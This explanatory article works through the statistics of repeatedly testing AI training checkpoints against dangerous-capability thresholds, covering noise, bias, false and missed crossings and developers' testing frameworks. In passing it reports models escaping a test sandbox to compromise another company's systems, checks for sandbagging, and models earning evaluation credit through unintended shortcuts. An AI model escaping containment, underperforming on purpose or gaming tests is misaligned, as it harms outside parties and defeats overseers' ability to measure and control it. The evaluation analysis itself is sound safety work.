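# Multiple testing when AI training checkpoints are evaluated repeatedly against fixed capability thresholds

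## What does it mean for a checkpoint to cross a capability threshold?

Multiple testing means running many statistical tests and acting on the results together. A test that rarely gives a wrong result will eventually give one if people run it often enough. Developers of large AI models face this problem because they check a model for dangerous abilities many times during training, each time against the same fixed threshold. Every check is noisy, so the developer may pay for safeguards the model does not yet need if chance pushes a score up, or carry on without safeguards it does need if chance pushes the score down.

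Training takes weeks or months, and the developer periodically saves a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint* (some developers call it a snapshot). A developer can make several *variants* from one checkpoint, which differ in their safeguards, settings or post-training, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. For example, a helpful-only variant lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. A *rerun* repeats the same test on the same checkpoint. A new checkpoint or variant may be more capable than the last one, but any difference between the results of two reruns is due to chance.

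According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, a capability becomes dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on someone's ability to cause harm, so an impressive ability isn't necessarily dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview by the developers' industry body, includes a typical example of a model that helps people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. Testing before release gives the developer time to put safeguards in place.

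There are also reasons to test during training. A model can do damage before it is released. CSIS recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Some developers' own rules also apply during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, regardless of any plans for release. A developer who tested only the finished model would discover a Critical capability too late to comply. However, the Frontier Model Forum points out that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning.

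### From a threshold in words to a trigger score

A *capability threshold* is the level of true ability at which the developer must act, usually by adding stronger safeguards. Companies define these thresholds in words. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, beyond what 2021 tools offered. No automated test measures that directly, so the developer chooses a test on which performance should track the ability and decides in advance what score will count as a warning. OpenAI calls this score an indicative threshold, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls it an alert threshold. Both are *trigger scores*, observed scores at which a simple procedure treats the capability threshold as crossed.

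In practice, a trigger score usually prompts a closer look. Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, where the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. In preliminary results, it then solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate attacks from end to end, and Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the capability level described in words. OpenAI likewise makes its final determination by judging all the available evidence. An error rate computed for a trigger score therefore describes only how reliably the score reflects the model's ability. Corrections for multiple testing do not address whether the score is good evidence of the danger described in words, which experts in the field have to judge.

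A trigger score also depends on how the developer counts a success. Google DeepMind ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each cybersecurity challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Under that rule, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and is almost certain to solve it in 200. A score of 11 out of 12 on such a test is the number of challenges solved at least once, not an average success rate, and can't be interpreted without knowing the number of attempts.

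### The score, the true success rate and two sources of noise

A checkpoint's *true success rate* is the share of tasks it would solve if the developer had an endless supply of the relevant kind. The score on a finite test only estimates that rate. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two measures that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the larger population of similar questions. A capability threshold concerns generalized accuracy, because an attacker will not be limited to the tasks in the developer's test. Estimates of generalized accuracy are also more uncertain, and NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

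The score misses the true success rate for two reasons, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise comes from the model's random responses to a fixed task: a language model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same checkpoint may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks. The developer happened to collect these hundred and not another, equally suitable hundred, and some sets are easier than others. The two variances add up:

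total variance = prediction variance + data variance

Suppose a developer draws n tasks independently, and a checkpoint attempts each one once and either solves or fails it. If the checkpoint's true success rate is p, the typical distance between its score and that rate is the binomial standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of 50% on 100 tasks, this is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Wang uses the same figure to show why 52 correct answers out of 100 are not a reliable improvement on 50. Halving the error requires four times as many tasks.

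Many tests of dangerous capabilities are much smaller than that. With 12 tasks, the standard error at a 50% success rate is about 14 percentage points, and the usual way of turning it into an interval, which assumes that scores follow a normal curve, becomes unreliable. For 11 successes out of 12, this method gives a 95% interval from 76% to 107%, although no success rate can exceed 100%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that standard errors invite overconfidence for this reason, and reports that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers give any statistics.

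How the 5 points divide between the two sources depends on the tasks. Suppose a checkpoint has a true success rate of 50%, with half the tasks in the population easy for it (it solves each with probability 80%) and half hard (20%). On a 100-task test, the prediction noise is then 4 points and the data noise 3 points. Because variances add, the total is √(16 + 9) = 5 points. If the model instead had a 50% chance of solving every task, all 5 points would be prediction noise. If it always solved half the tasks and never solved the others, all 5 would be data noise, and every rerun of the same test would give the same score. Real tests also differ in this way. NIST describes two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On one set, word problems about small tables, the models were more consistent when given the same question again, but their performance varied more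 from question to question. On the other, which asks whether arguments are logically valid, the pattern was reversed.

Rerunning the evaluation reduces only prediction noise. In the example with easy and hard tasks, averaging four runs lowers the total noise from 5 points to 3.6, but only adding tasks can lower it below 3. Fixing the model's random seed doesn't solve this either. Wang calls it brittle because it works only on the exact same model, and a new checkpoint is a different model.

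A plot of scores against training time can mislead because every checkpoint on it answered the same questions, so the line's fluctuations reflect prediction noise but not data noise. Wang finds that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when two models are compared on the same questions, which would make reruns very effective. In that comparison, much of the effect of question difficulty cancels. None of it cancels when a developer compares one checkpoint with a fixed threshold, so the finding may not apply there.

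### One test and its two errors

In the running example, a developer gives a test of 100 tasks to 20 checkpoints. The capability threshold is a true success rate of 60%, and the trigger score is 60 tasks solved. Any checkpoint below the threshold has a true success rate of 50%.

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that stands unless the data are strong enough to reject it. Here the null hypothesis is that the checkpoint is below the threshold, and the developer rejects it when the score reaches 60. A more cautious developer could start from the opposite claim. The test can err through a *false crossing*, where the score reaches 60 although the checkpoint is below the threshold, or a *missed crossing*, where the score stays below 60 although the checkpoint is at or above the threshold. The *significance level* of a test is the highest probability of a false rejection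 that the tester will tolerate. Its *power* is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false.

A checkpoint with a true rate of 50% has about a 2.8% chance of solving at least 60 of the 100 tasks, which is the sum of the binomial probabilities for 60 through 100 solved tasks. This is the chance of a false crossing in one test, so the test meets a significance level of 3%. A checkpoint exactly at the threshold, with a true rate of 60%, has about a 46% chance of solving 59 or fewer. A single test therefore misses this real crossing almost half the time, and its power is only 54%.

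Checkpoints do not really come in two kinds only, and the chance of reaching the trigger changes smoothly with ability:

| True success rate | Chance of solving 60 or more | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8% | 2.8% (false crossing) |
| 55% | 18% | 18% (false crossing) |
| 59% | 46% | 46% (false crossing) |
| 60% | 54% | 46% (missed crossing) |
| 70% | 99% | 1% (missed crossing) |

The 2.8% figure therefore depends on checkpoints below the threshold being well below it. No test with 100 tasks can reliably distinguish 59% from 60%. Test designers often assume a clear gap, which is reasonable if triggering the safeguards early, for a checkpoint just under the threshold, would do little harm.

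A larger test would not by itself reduce the 46% chance of a missed crossing. As long as the trigger score sits exactly at the threshold, a checkpoint with a true rate of 60% will fall short about half the time, whether the test has 100 tasks or 10,000. The trigger has to be below the threshold. With 100 tasks and a trigger of 55, the chance of a missed crossing drops to 13%, but the chance of a false crossing rises to 18%. Moving the trigger only trades one error for the other, so reducing both requires more tasks. With 400 tasks and a trigger of 220, which is again 55%, both chances are below 3%.

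The 2.8% chance of a false crossing is an average over all the sets of 100 tasks that the developer might have drawn, and data noise makes the chance vary from set to set. Suppose again that half the population of tasks is easy for the checkpoint and half is hard. The chance of a false crossing is about 5% if the developer's set contains 55 easy tasks and about 0.1% if it contains 45. Since the developer gives the same set to all 20 checkpoints, that one draw affects every test in the series.

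### Noise and bias

Unlike noise, which pushes a score up or down at random, bias pushes it the same way every time. The bias that matters most for dangerous capabilities is *under-elicitation*, a failure to draw out what a model can do. A model may refuse the test questions because of its safety training, or it may lack the tools or time that a determined user would give it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) stresses the harness, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools, keep track of its work and retry failed steps. A model may finish a long task in one harness but never complete it in a simpler one. Performance also depends on how many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) the model is allowed to use. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens,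 performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit.

In the running example, suppose that a checkpoint would solve 60% of tasks with good tools but solves only 50% in the developer's harness. Its chance of reaching the trigger falls from 54% to 2.8%. Reruns do not help, because they all use the same harness. Adding tasks makes the problem worse, because the estimate becomes more precise but stays centered on 50%. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error is only half a point. Statistical corrections for repeated testing do not help either, because they account for chance, and this error comes from the harness. A correction that raises the trigger score to guard against false crossings makes the developer even less likely to notice the checkpoint.

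OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the strongest available settings and a variant of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. It also asks evaluators to report a score as a lower bound when performance is still improving with a larger budget.

Bias can also raise scores. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the model may find a shortcut that earns credit without the ability being tested. When METR, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.4, the first results implied that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from such shortcuts, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

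## How often are checkpoints tested, and what happens to the scores?

The running example has 20 checkpoints, one test and one attempt at each task. Developers seldom publish these numbers for real models, but some describe their procedure in enough detail for a rough count. One of the clearer descriptions is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes when it releases a model.

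### The Claude 4 procedure

Anthropic tested both models throughout training to follow how their dangerous capabilities developed. For each model, it tested several checkpoints with safety training, several helpful-only checkpoints and the final release candidate. Where possible, it ran each one in both a standard mode and an extended mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. It generally repeated every evaluation on every checkpoint.

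The Anthropic team that ran the tests then compiled the scores from all checkpoints into one report on the model's capabilities, and a second team reviewed and criticized it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, made the decision. They considered both what the release candidates could do and the trend during training, so they saw high scores from early checkpoints but did not base the decision on those scores alone. Whether a developer should act on the highest score depends on which error it most wants to avoid. The public saw fewer scores than the executives, because the results in the card come from the final model unless Anthropic notes otherwise.

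Anthropic called this pooling conservative, and explained that some checkpoints had done better on tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. These may be real differences, since further training can strengthen one skill at the expense of another, but chance would produce the same pattern. Suppose two checkpoints are equally capable in all three domains. Ignoring ties, the same checkpoint will lead in all three only a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). The rest of the time, the two will seem to have different strengths. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, the prediction noise on a 100-task test was 4 points, so the gap between the scores of two equally capable checkpoints would have a standard deviation of √(16 + 16), or about 5.7 points.

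Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it was considering for Opus 4. It chose the stricter set because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold for weapons development, although it had not concluded that the model had done so. For Opus 4, Anthropic therefore came close to using the cautious null hypothesis, under which a model counts as above the threshold until the tests show otherwise.

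### How many scores does one release produce?

The card lists 23 tests of dangerous capabilities, not counting human trials, sessions with expert testers, a staff survey and assessments by outside organizations. Anthropic doesn't say how many checkpoints there were, but "multiple" means at least two. Counting two checkpoints with safety training, two helpful-only ones and one release candidate gives five for each model. With two modes, each test then yields ten scores per model.

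| Domain | Tests | Scores for one model | Scores for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7 | 70 | 140 |
| Autonomy | 9 | 90 | 180 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 70 | 140 |
| Total | 23 | 230 | 460 |

The true number could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic did not run both modes in every case. If the release candidate was also one of the checkpoints with safety training, the total for one model falls to 184. The true number could also be much higher, because "multiple" may mean six or ten, and some of the 23 headings cover more than one task. The count also leaves out repeated attempts at the same task.

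Ten scores per test is half the number in the running example. However, a developer who asks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon looks at all seven biology tests, which produced about 70 scores for Opus 4 alone. These scores are far from independent, since they come from a few closely related checkpoints that answered the same questions. The tests also have different trigger scores, so these 70 opportunities for error can't be converted directly into an error rate.

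### What do the 2026 system cards report?

In 2026, Anthropic continued to test several checkpoints during training, according to its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July) and its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September). In both cases, Anthropic based its final decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The descriptions of these tests don't include the number of checkpoints.

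Anthropic ran its dangerous-capability tests on at least four checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in the year. The minimum comes from Anthropic's account of how it looked for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from tests of two partly trained checkpoints, the final one, and a helpful-only one. According to Mowshowitz, it also examined by hand the cases in which a later checkpoint scored much lower than an earlier one. That is a sensible place to look for sandbagging, but with many tests and checkpoints, some large drops will occur by chance, often because the earlier score was a lucky one.

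The scores in one card can also come from different checkpoints. Several of the chemical and biological scores for Mythos 5.1 come from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, because safety training made the model prone to refuse some of the tasks. Anthropic reports this in the detailed section on those tests, although its summary states that it ran all the evaluations on the final checkpoint. Using the earlier checkpoint guards against under-elicitation, but the published scores then come from a different point in training than the released model.

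Some of these scores were close to their trigger. Two long tasks test whether a model can plan, from start to finish, how to acquire a dangerous virus, and Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. If chance moves the first score by more than about 0.01, a rerun could easily have put it below 0.80. A lower score would have changed little. Anthropic had already treated earlier, less capable models as having this level of capability, called CB-1, and it gave Mythos 5.1 the corresponding safeguards.

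A change in the software that runs a test can affect scores as much as a new checkpoint. Before testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard these shifts as meaningful differences in capability. All the scores were far above the trigger of 0.221, the average among human experts, but a shift of 0.03 or 0.04 could decide whether a model near the trigger reaches it.

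The rule for combining results also affects which error is more likely. In another test, the model tries to design DNA fragments for ten pathogens so that the fragments get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic registers even low concern only if the model meets five criteria for all ten pathogens with at least one method. Mythos 5.1 met them for one pathogen. Requiring success on every item makes false crossings rare and missed crossings common. If a model had a 90% chance of success on each pathogen, independently of the others, it would clear all ten with a given method only about 35% of the time. Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved after a single success, which tends to have the opposite effect.

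For the virology questions and the DNA test, Anthropic reports averages over repeated trials with 95% bootstrap intervals. To compute a bootstrap interval, an evaluator draws many random samples from the collected results, averages each sample, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of those averages. Redrawing only the attempts at each question captures prediction noise, so the evaluator also has to redraw the questions to capture data noise.

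A score in the trigger range does not always lead a developer to conclude that the threshold was crossed. On a test of whether models can run online influence campaigns, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models) and used simulated people as targets. These objections are reasonable, but a developer that raises such objections only after a high score will report fewer false crossings and miss more real ones, so the error rate of the trigger score no longer describes the whole procedure.

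Developers may also decide what to rerun after they have seen the results. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a correction to the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In a version with several cooperating agents, an improved check flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still solved 8 of them, which lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Removing invalid successes corrects a bias, but rerunning only solved problems can never raise the score, because the model gets no second attempt at problems it failed by bad luck. For the single-agent version, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring configuration. The effect was small, and BrowseComp does not measure a dangerous capability, but losing three successes on a 12-task test would lower the score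 by 25 percentage points.

### From fixed schedules to judgment

The first safety frameworks tied testing to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase and also every three months. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from the same year, included tests at every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

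Rules of this kind produce few rounds of tests because effective compute must grow by a fixed factor before each new round. If compute grows 100-fold, a developer that tests at every doubling runs 6 rounds (2⁶ = 64 and 2⁷ = 128). It would run 3 rounds if it tested at every fourfold increase, and 2 if it tested at every sixfold increase. The calendar rule would add about 4 rounds a year. An outsider can work out the planned number of rounds from such a schedule, but not how many checkpoints, variants and reruns each round includes.

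Anthropic's 2026 cards contain a looser description. The company commits to evaluating its models regularly and generally tests several checkpoints during training. It may skip the most laborious work, such as trials with human participants, for a model that does not advance the frontier. This saves effort when a result is unlikely to change the decision. It also makes the number of tests depend on what the developer already believes about the model.

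Anthropic has also changed how it uses its thresholds. Once it has put in place the safeguards that a threshold requires, Anthropic considers it "less consequential" to determine exactly whether a model has crossed that threshold, and may discuss the question in less detail. It treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is broadly more capable than predecessors it had already treated that way. A missed crossing on a later CB-1 test therefore does little harm, since the safeguards stay in place. A false crossing has more lasting effects, because later models inherit the classification and the burdens that come with it.

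The wording of a threshold can change too. The next level, CB-2, concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz reports that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy narrowed this threshold. It used to cover significant help to attackers in general, but now a model must be able to stand in for the scarce experts whose skills are the main obstacle. He argues that this is strictly harder to reach and therefore weakens the policy. He also objects that Anthropic calls the change a clarification in its system card but a revision in the policy itself. An error rate applies to one fixed threshold, so a developer can't treat results from before and after the change as one series of tests. A trigger score that suited the old definition may also be too low for the new one.

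### Trigger points in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers the most capable models. Under Measure 1.2 of that chapter, developers run lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains, they must then complete a full risk assessment before they place the model on the market.

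The lighter evaluations need not meet Appendix 3 of the chapter, which requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is correct under the test's conditions and not an artifact of poor method, and externally valid if it also holds outside the test. The exemption makes frequent testing practical, but it applies to the tests that a developer repeats most often during training, where errors have the most opportunities to accumulate.

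A missed crossing during training need not lead to an unsafe release, because the full assessment takes place whether or not a lighter test indicated a crossing. But it can leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards inside the company for weeks, which is the situation OpenAI's Critical level is meant to prevent. A false crossing at a trigger point matters less if the developer responds with a more careful test, and the combined error rate of the two tests can be calculated.

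The chapter also states, as a general principle, that developers will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A small test can meet that condition if the score is very low. In the running example, a checkpoint that solves 20 of 100 tasks almost certainly has a true success rate below 60%, provided that the test drew out its full ability. A checkpoint that solves 57 could plausibly have a true rate of 60% or higher, so it would need closer examination.

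According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities in advance. They choose how much risk is acceptable, but they can't freely adjust that level just before a release. Fixing the criteria in advance also helps statistically, because nobody could calculate the chance of a false or missed crossing if developers could change the criteria after seeing the scores.

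### What do evaluators have to disclose?

Evaluators can also draw on general, voluntary guidance for automated tests of language models, which NIST published in draft form in January 2026. One of the draft's three main parts covers analyzing and reporting results. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists developers and outside evaluators among the intended readers.

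The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators who run automated tests. The Network asks them to report uncertainty, for example with standard errors or confidence intervals, and to run several trials of each task. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, including how to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

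An evaluator may try dozens of prompts and settings to draw out a model's best performance. This is a form of multiple testing, and the best result will be partly luck. The Network therefore recommends that evaluators explore with a handful of tasks, use 70% to 80% to choose the settings, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The luck that helped a setting get chosen does not carry over to the tasks kept for the final score.

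Reserving tasks in this way makes the final score less precise when the test is small. In the running example, it would leave 20 to 30 of the 100 tasks for the final score, and the standard error at a true success rate of 50% would rise from 5 points to between 9 and 11. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large supply of tasks could reserve more of them. Reserving tasks also doesn't solve the problem of testing many checkpoints. If a developer uses the same reserved tasks for all 20 checkpoints, it has 20 chances of a false or missed crossing. If it then changes the training in response to those scores, the tasks are no longer fully held back.

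The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and to label each run as debugging, development or final testing. An auditor with access to these records could count the tests. The Network considers preregistration good practice, meaning that evaluators document and approve their experiments, along with draft reports of the results, before they start work on the model. A preregistered plan could specify the number of checkpoints and the trigger score.

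*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. Its example is a model that solves 83 of 100 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. This interval covers data noise as well as prediction noise.

Neither the Network nor the Canadian authors ask evaluators to publish the number of checkpoints, variants and reruns they tested, or to correct their results for that number. They do ask for intervals. A 95% interval is as reliable as stated if the evaluator decided to report that score before seeing it. But if the evaluator reports the highest of ten scores, its interval will tend to be too high, and a reader who does not know about the other nine cannot adjust it.

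## How fast do false and missed crossings accumulate?

An outsider who knows how many scores a developer looked at can work out how likely it was that chance alone would push at least one over the trigger. The calculation is simplest when the errors are independent, meaning that the error in one score gives no information about the error in the next.

Let α be the chance of a false crossing in one test, and m the number of tests. A single test avoids a false crossing with probability 1 − α. For independent tests these probabilities multiply, so all m tests avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m. The chance of at least one false crossing is therefore

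1 − (1 − α)^m

In the running example, α is 2.8% and m is 20. If every checkpoint has a true success rate of 50%, the developer has a 44% chance of seeing at least one false crossing. The risk grows faster at the common 5% significance level, for which Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, gives a figure of roughly 40% after ten tests.

It can be hard to tell what counts as a test. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) describes an analyst who browses several charts of census data before running one formal test. If she would have acted on a striking pattern in any of the charts, each chart was also a test. At the 5% level, her risk of a false discovery is 9.8% with two tests and 18.5% with four. For the same reason, a developer's m includes every score that would have prompted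 action if it had reached 60, including scores from variants and reruns, published or not.

The tests can have different values of α. If the first ten checkpoints have a true rate of 50% and the last ten have 55%, each of the later tests has an 18% chance of a false crossing, and the chance of at least one false crossing in the series rises from 44% to 90%. Most of these would come from checkpoints fairly close to the threshold, where acting early does less harm.

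### The highest score

The same effect biases the result upward if the developer picks the highest score, even though each individual score is unbiased. A single score from a checkpoint whose true score is 50% averages 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of the 20 scores averages 50 + 1.87 × 5, or about 59%.

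| Number of independent tests | Chance of at least one false crossing | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 50% |
| 5 | 13% | 56% |
| 10 | 25% | 58% |
| 20 | 44% | 59% |
| 50 | 76% | 61% |

The highest score rises more and more slowly as the developer adds tests. It still passes the trigger eventually, because a model can score above the trigger by luck on a test with any finite number of tasks. The lowest score is biased downward, which matters if a developer can choose which checkpoint to release.

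*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this bias on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. Some companies tested many private variants there and published only the best result; Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance. But a company that published only the better score would have gained several places by luck.

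How much a company gains by testing many variants is less clear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulations in which the best score rises by about 100 points with 10 variants in one passage, and by about 50 points with 20 variants in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the claim of 100 points or more and argues that the numbers behind the original plot are unrelated to Chatbot Arena. The simulated variants also differed in true skill, so part of any gain came from finding a better model. Regardless of this dispute, the best of several noisy scores is higher on average than a single score.

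### When checkpoints share the same tasks

The 44% figure assumes independent errors, but a developer who gives the same 100 tasks to all 20 checkpoints does not get them. If the set happens to be easy, every score is too high. The score of checkpoint k is then

score of checkpoint k = true success rate + T + R_k

T is the data noise, or task error, which all the checkpoints share. R_k is the prediction noise, or response error, of checkpoint k, independent of the other checkpoints' prediction noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) similarly splits the score on each question into the model's average over infinitely many attempts and a random remainder. The remainders of different models are uncorrelated, so any correlation between the models' scores comes from the questions they share.

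If all the checkpoints find the same tasks hard, the correlation between two scores, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from the tasks:

ρ = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of R)

In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, the standard deviation was 3 points for T and 4 points for R, so ρ = 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36.

Measurements on real models give similar correlations. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models on popular tests. Wang finds that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is usually about the same as the variance of one score. If both scores have variance V, this implies a correlation ρ of about 0.5, because the variance of their difference is 2V(1 − ρ).

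These figures compare different models. Task difficulty is probably more similar across checkpoints from one training run. Wang used a test of fixing software bugs to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The choice of tasks added only about a sixth as much noise to the difference between their scores as random variation in responses did, so the two runs shared nearly all of the task error. Even so, ρ cannot reach 1 while a checkpoint's answers vary between attempts.

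Fluctuations between checkpoints don't include T, so they can make a test look more precise than it is. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and the scores stayed within 1.7 percentage points of each other. Thirty independent draws from a normal curve typically span about four standard deviations, so this range suggests noise of only about 0.4 points, not counting T.

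The earlier example of easy and hard tasks shows how a shared error affects the chance of a false crossing. If the developer's set contains 55 easy tasks, each 50% checkpoint has about a 5% chance of reaching the trigger, and the chance that at least one of 20 reaches it is about two in three. If the set contains 45 easy tasks, that chance is about 2%. Averaged over all the sets the developer might have drawn, the chance of at least one false crossing is 28%, compared with 44% for independent errors.

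Das and Bhandari (2019), in *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution*, give the general formula for scores that follow a normal curve and are all equally correlated:

chance of at least one false crossing = 1 − E[Φ((c + √ρ Z)/√(1 − ρ))^m]

Here c is the trigger's distance above the mean in standard errors (1.90 in the running example), and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Z is a standard normal variable representing the luck of the task draw, and E is the average over Z. For a given draw of tasks, only the response errors remain, and they are independent, so the formula multiplies the m probabilities as before and then averages over the draws.

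The two extremes don't require the formula. If ρ = 0, the errors are independent and the chance of at least one false crossing is 44%. If ρ = 1, all 20 scores have the same error, so either all of them cross or none do, and the chance is 2.8%, the same as for a single test.

The expected number of false crossings is 20 × 2.8%, or 0.57 per series, whether the errors are independent or identical, because expected values add up even when errors are correlated. Correlation changes only how the false crossings are distributed across series. Independent errors produce many series with one or two false crossings, while identical errors produce 20 at once in 2.8% of series and none in the rest.

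| Correlation ρ | Chance of at least one false crossing in 20 tests | Average number of false crossings when there is at least one | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 1.3 | 59% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 1.9 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 2.5 | 57% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 3.6 | 55% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 20 | 50% |

If three checkpoints in a series cross a threshold on the same tasks, the second and third crossings are weaker confirmation of the first than a developer may assume, because one sample of tasks that happened to be easy could have produced all three.

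The chance of a false crossing falls almost in a straight line as ρ rises. Das and Bhandari prove that the line between the two extremes is an upper bound when the number of tests is very large and each α is correspondingly small. With 20 checkpoints, the line is a good approximation but not a guaranteed bound. At ρ = 0.7 it gives 15%, slightly below the true 16%. *Asymptotics in Multiple Hypotheses Testing under Dependence* (2024) notes that this result and several related ones assume normally distributed scores. That assumption is reasonable for 100 tasks but not for 12.

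A developer who doesn't know ρ can use a limit that needs no assumption about how the errors are related. This is the union bound:

chance of at least one false crossing ≤ mα

The chance that a series has at least one false crossing can't exceed the expected number of false crossings, mα, because each such series adds at least one to the count. In the running example the bound is 57%, well above the true figure for any positive correlation. With 36 or more tests, it passes 100% and provides no information. The bound is tight when mα is small. For two tests it gives 5.7%, and the exact figure for independent errors is 5.6%.

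### Missed crossings and delay

Although repeated testing makes false crossings more likely, it makes missed crossings less likely if the model stays above the threshold once it gets there. Suppose the true success rate is 50% for the first 14 checkpoints, reaches 60% at checkpoint 15 and stays there. The test of checkpoint 15 has a 46% chance of missing the crossing. Five more tests follow, and if the errors are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 0.46^6, or about 1%.

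The developer may still notice the crossing late. The chance of detecting it is 54% at checkpoint 15, rising to 79% by checkpoint 16 and 90% by checkpoint 17. If training continued for as long as necessary, detection would take 1.8 tests on average, so the crossing would go unnoticed for a little less than one interval between checkpoints, or about six days if checkpoints are a week apart. During that time, the developer would be training and perhaps using the model internally without the required safeguards.

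A false crossing can also occur before checkpoint 15. With independent errors, the first score to reach the trigger comes too early in 33% of series, on time at checkpoint 15 in 36%, and late in 30%. In fewer than 1%, no score ever reaches the trigger.

Reusing the same tasks makes it much more likely that repeated tests will all miss a crossing. If the task set is unusually hard, checkpoint 15 is likely to score too low, and so are the next five. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all six tests miss the crossing is about 12%, compared with 1% if the errors are independent. The chance is 6% with a correlation of 0.3 and 19% with 0.7. If the errors were identical, it would be 46%, the same as for a single test, because the other five would add no information.

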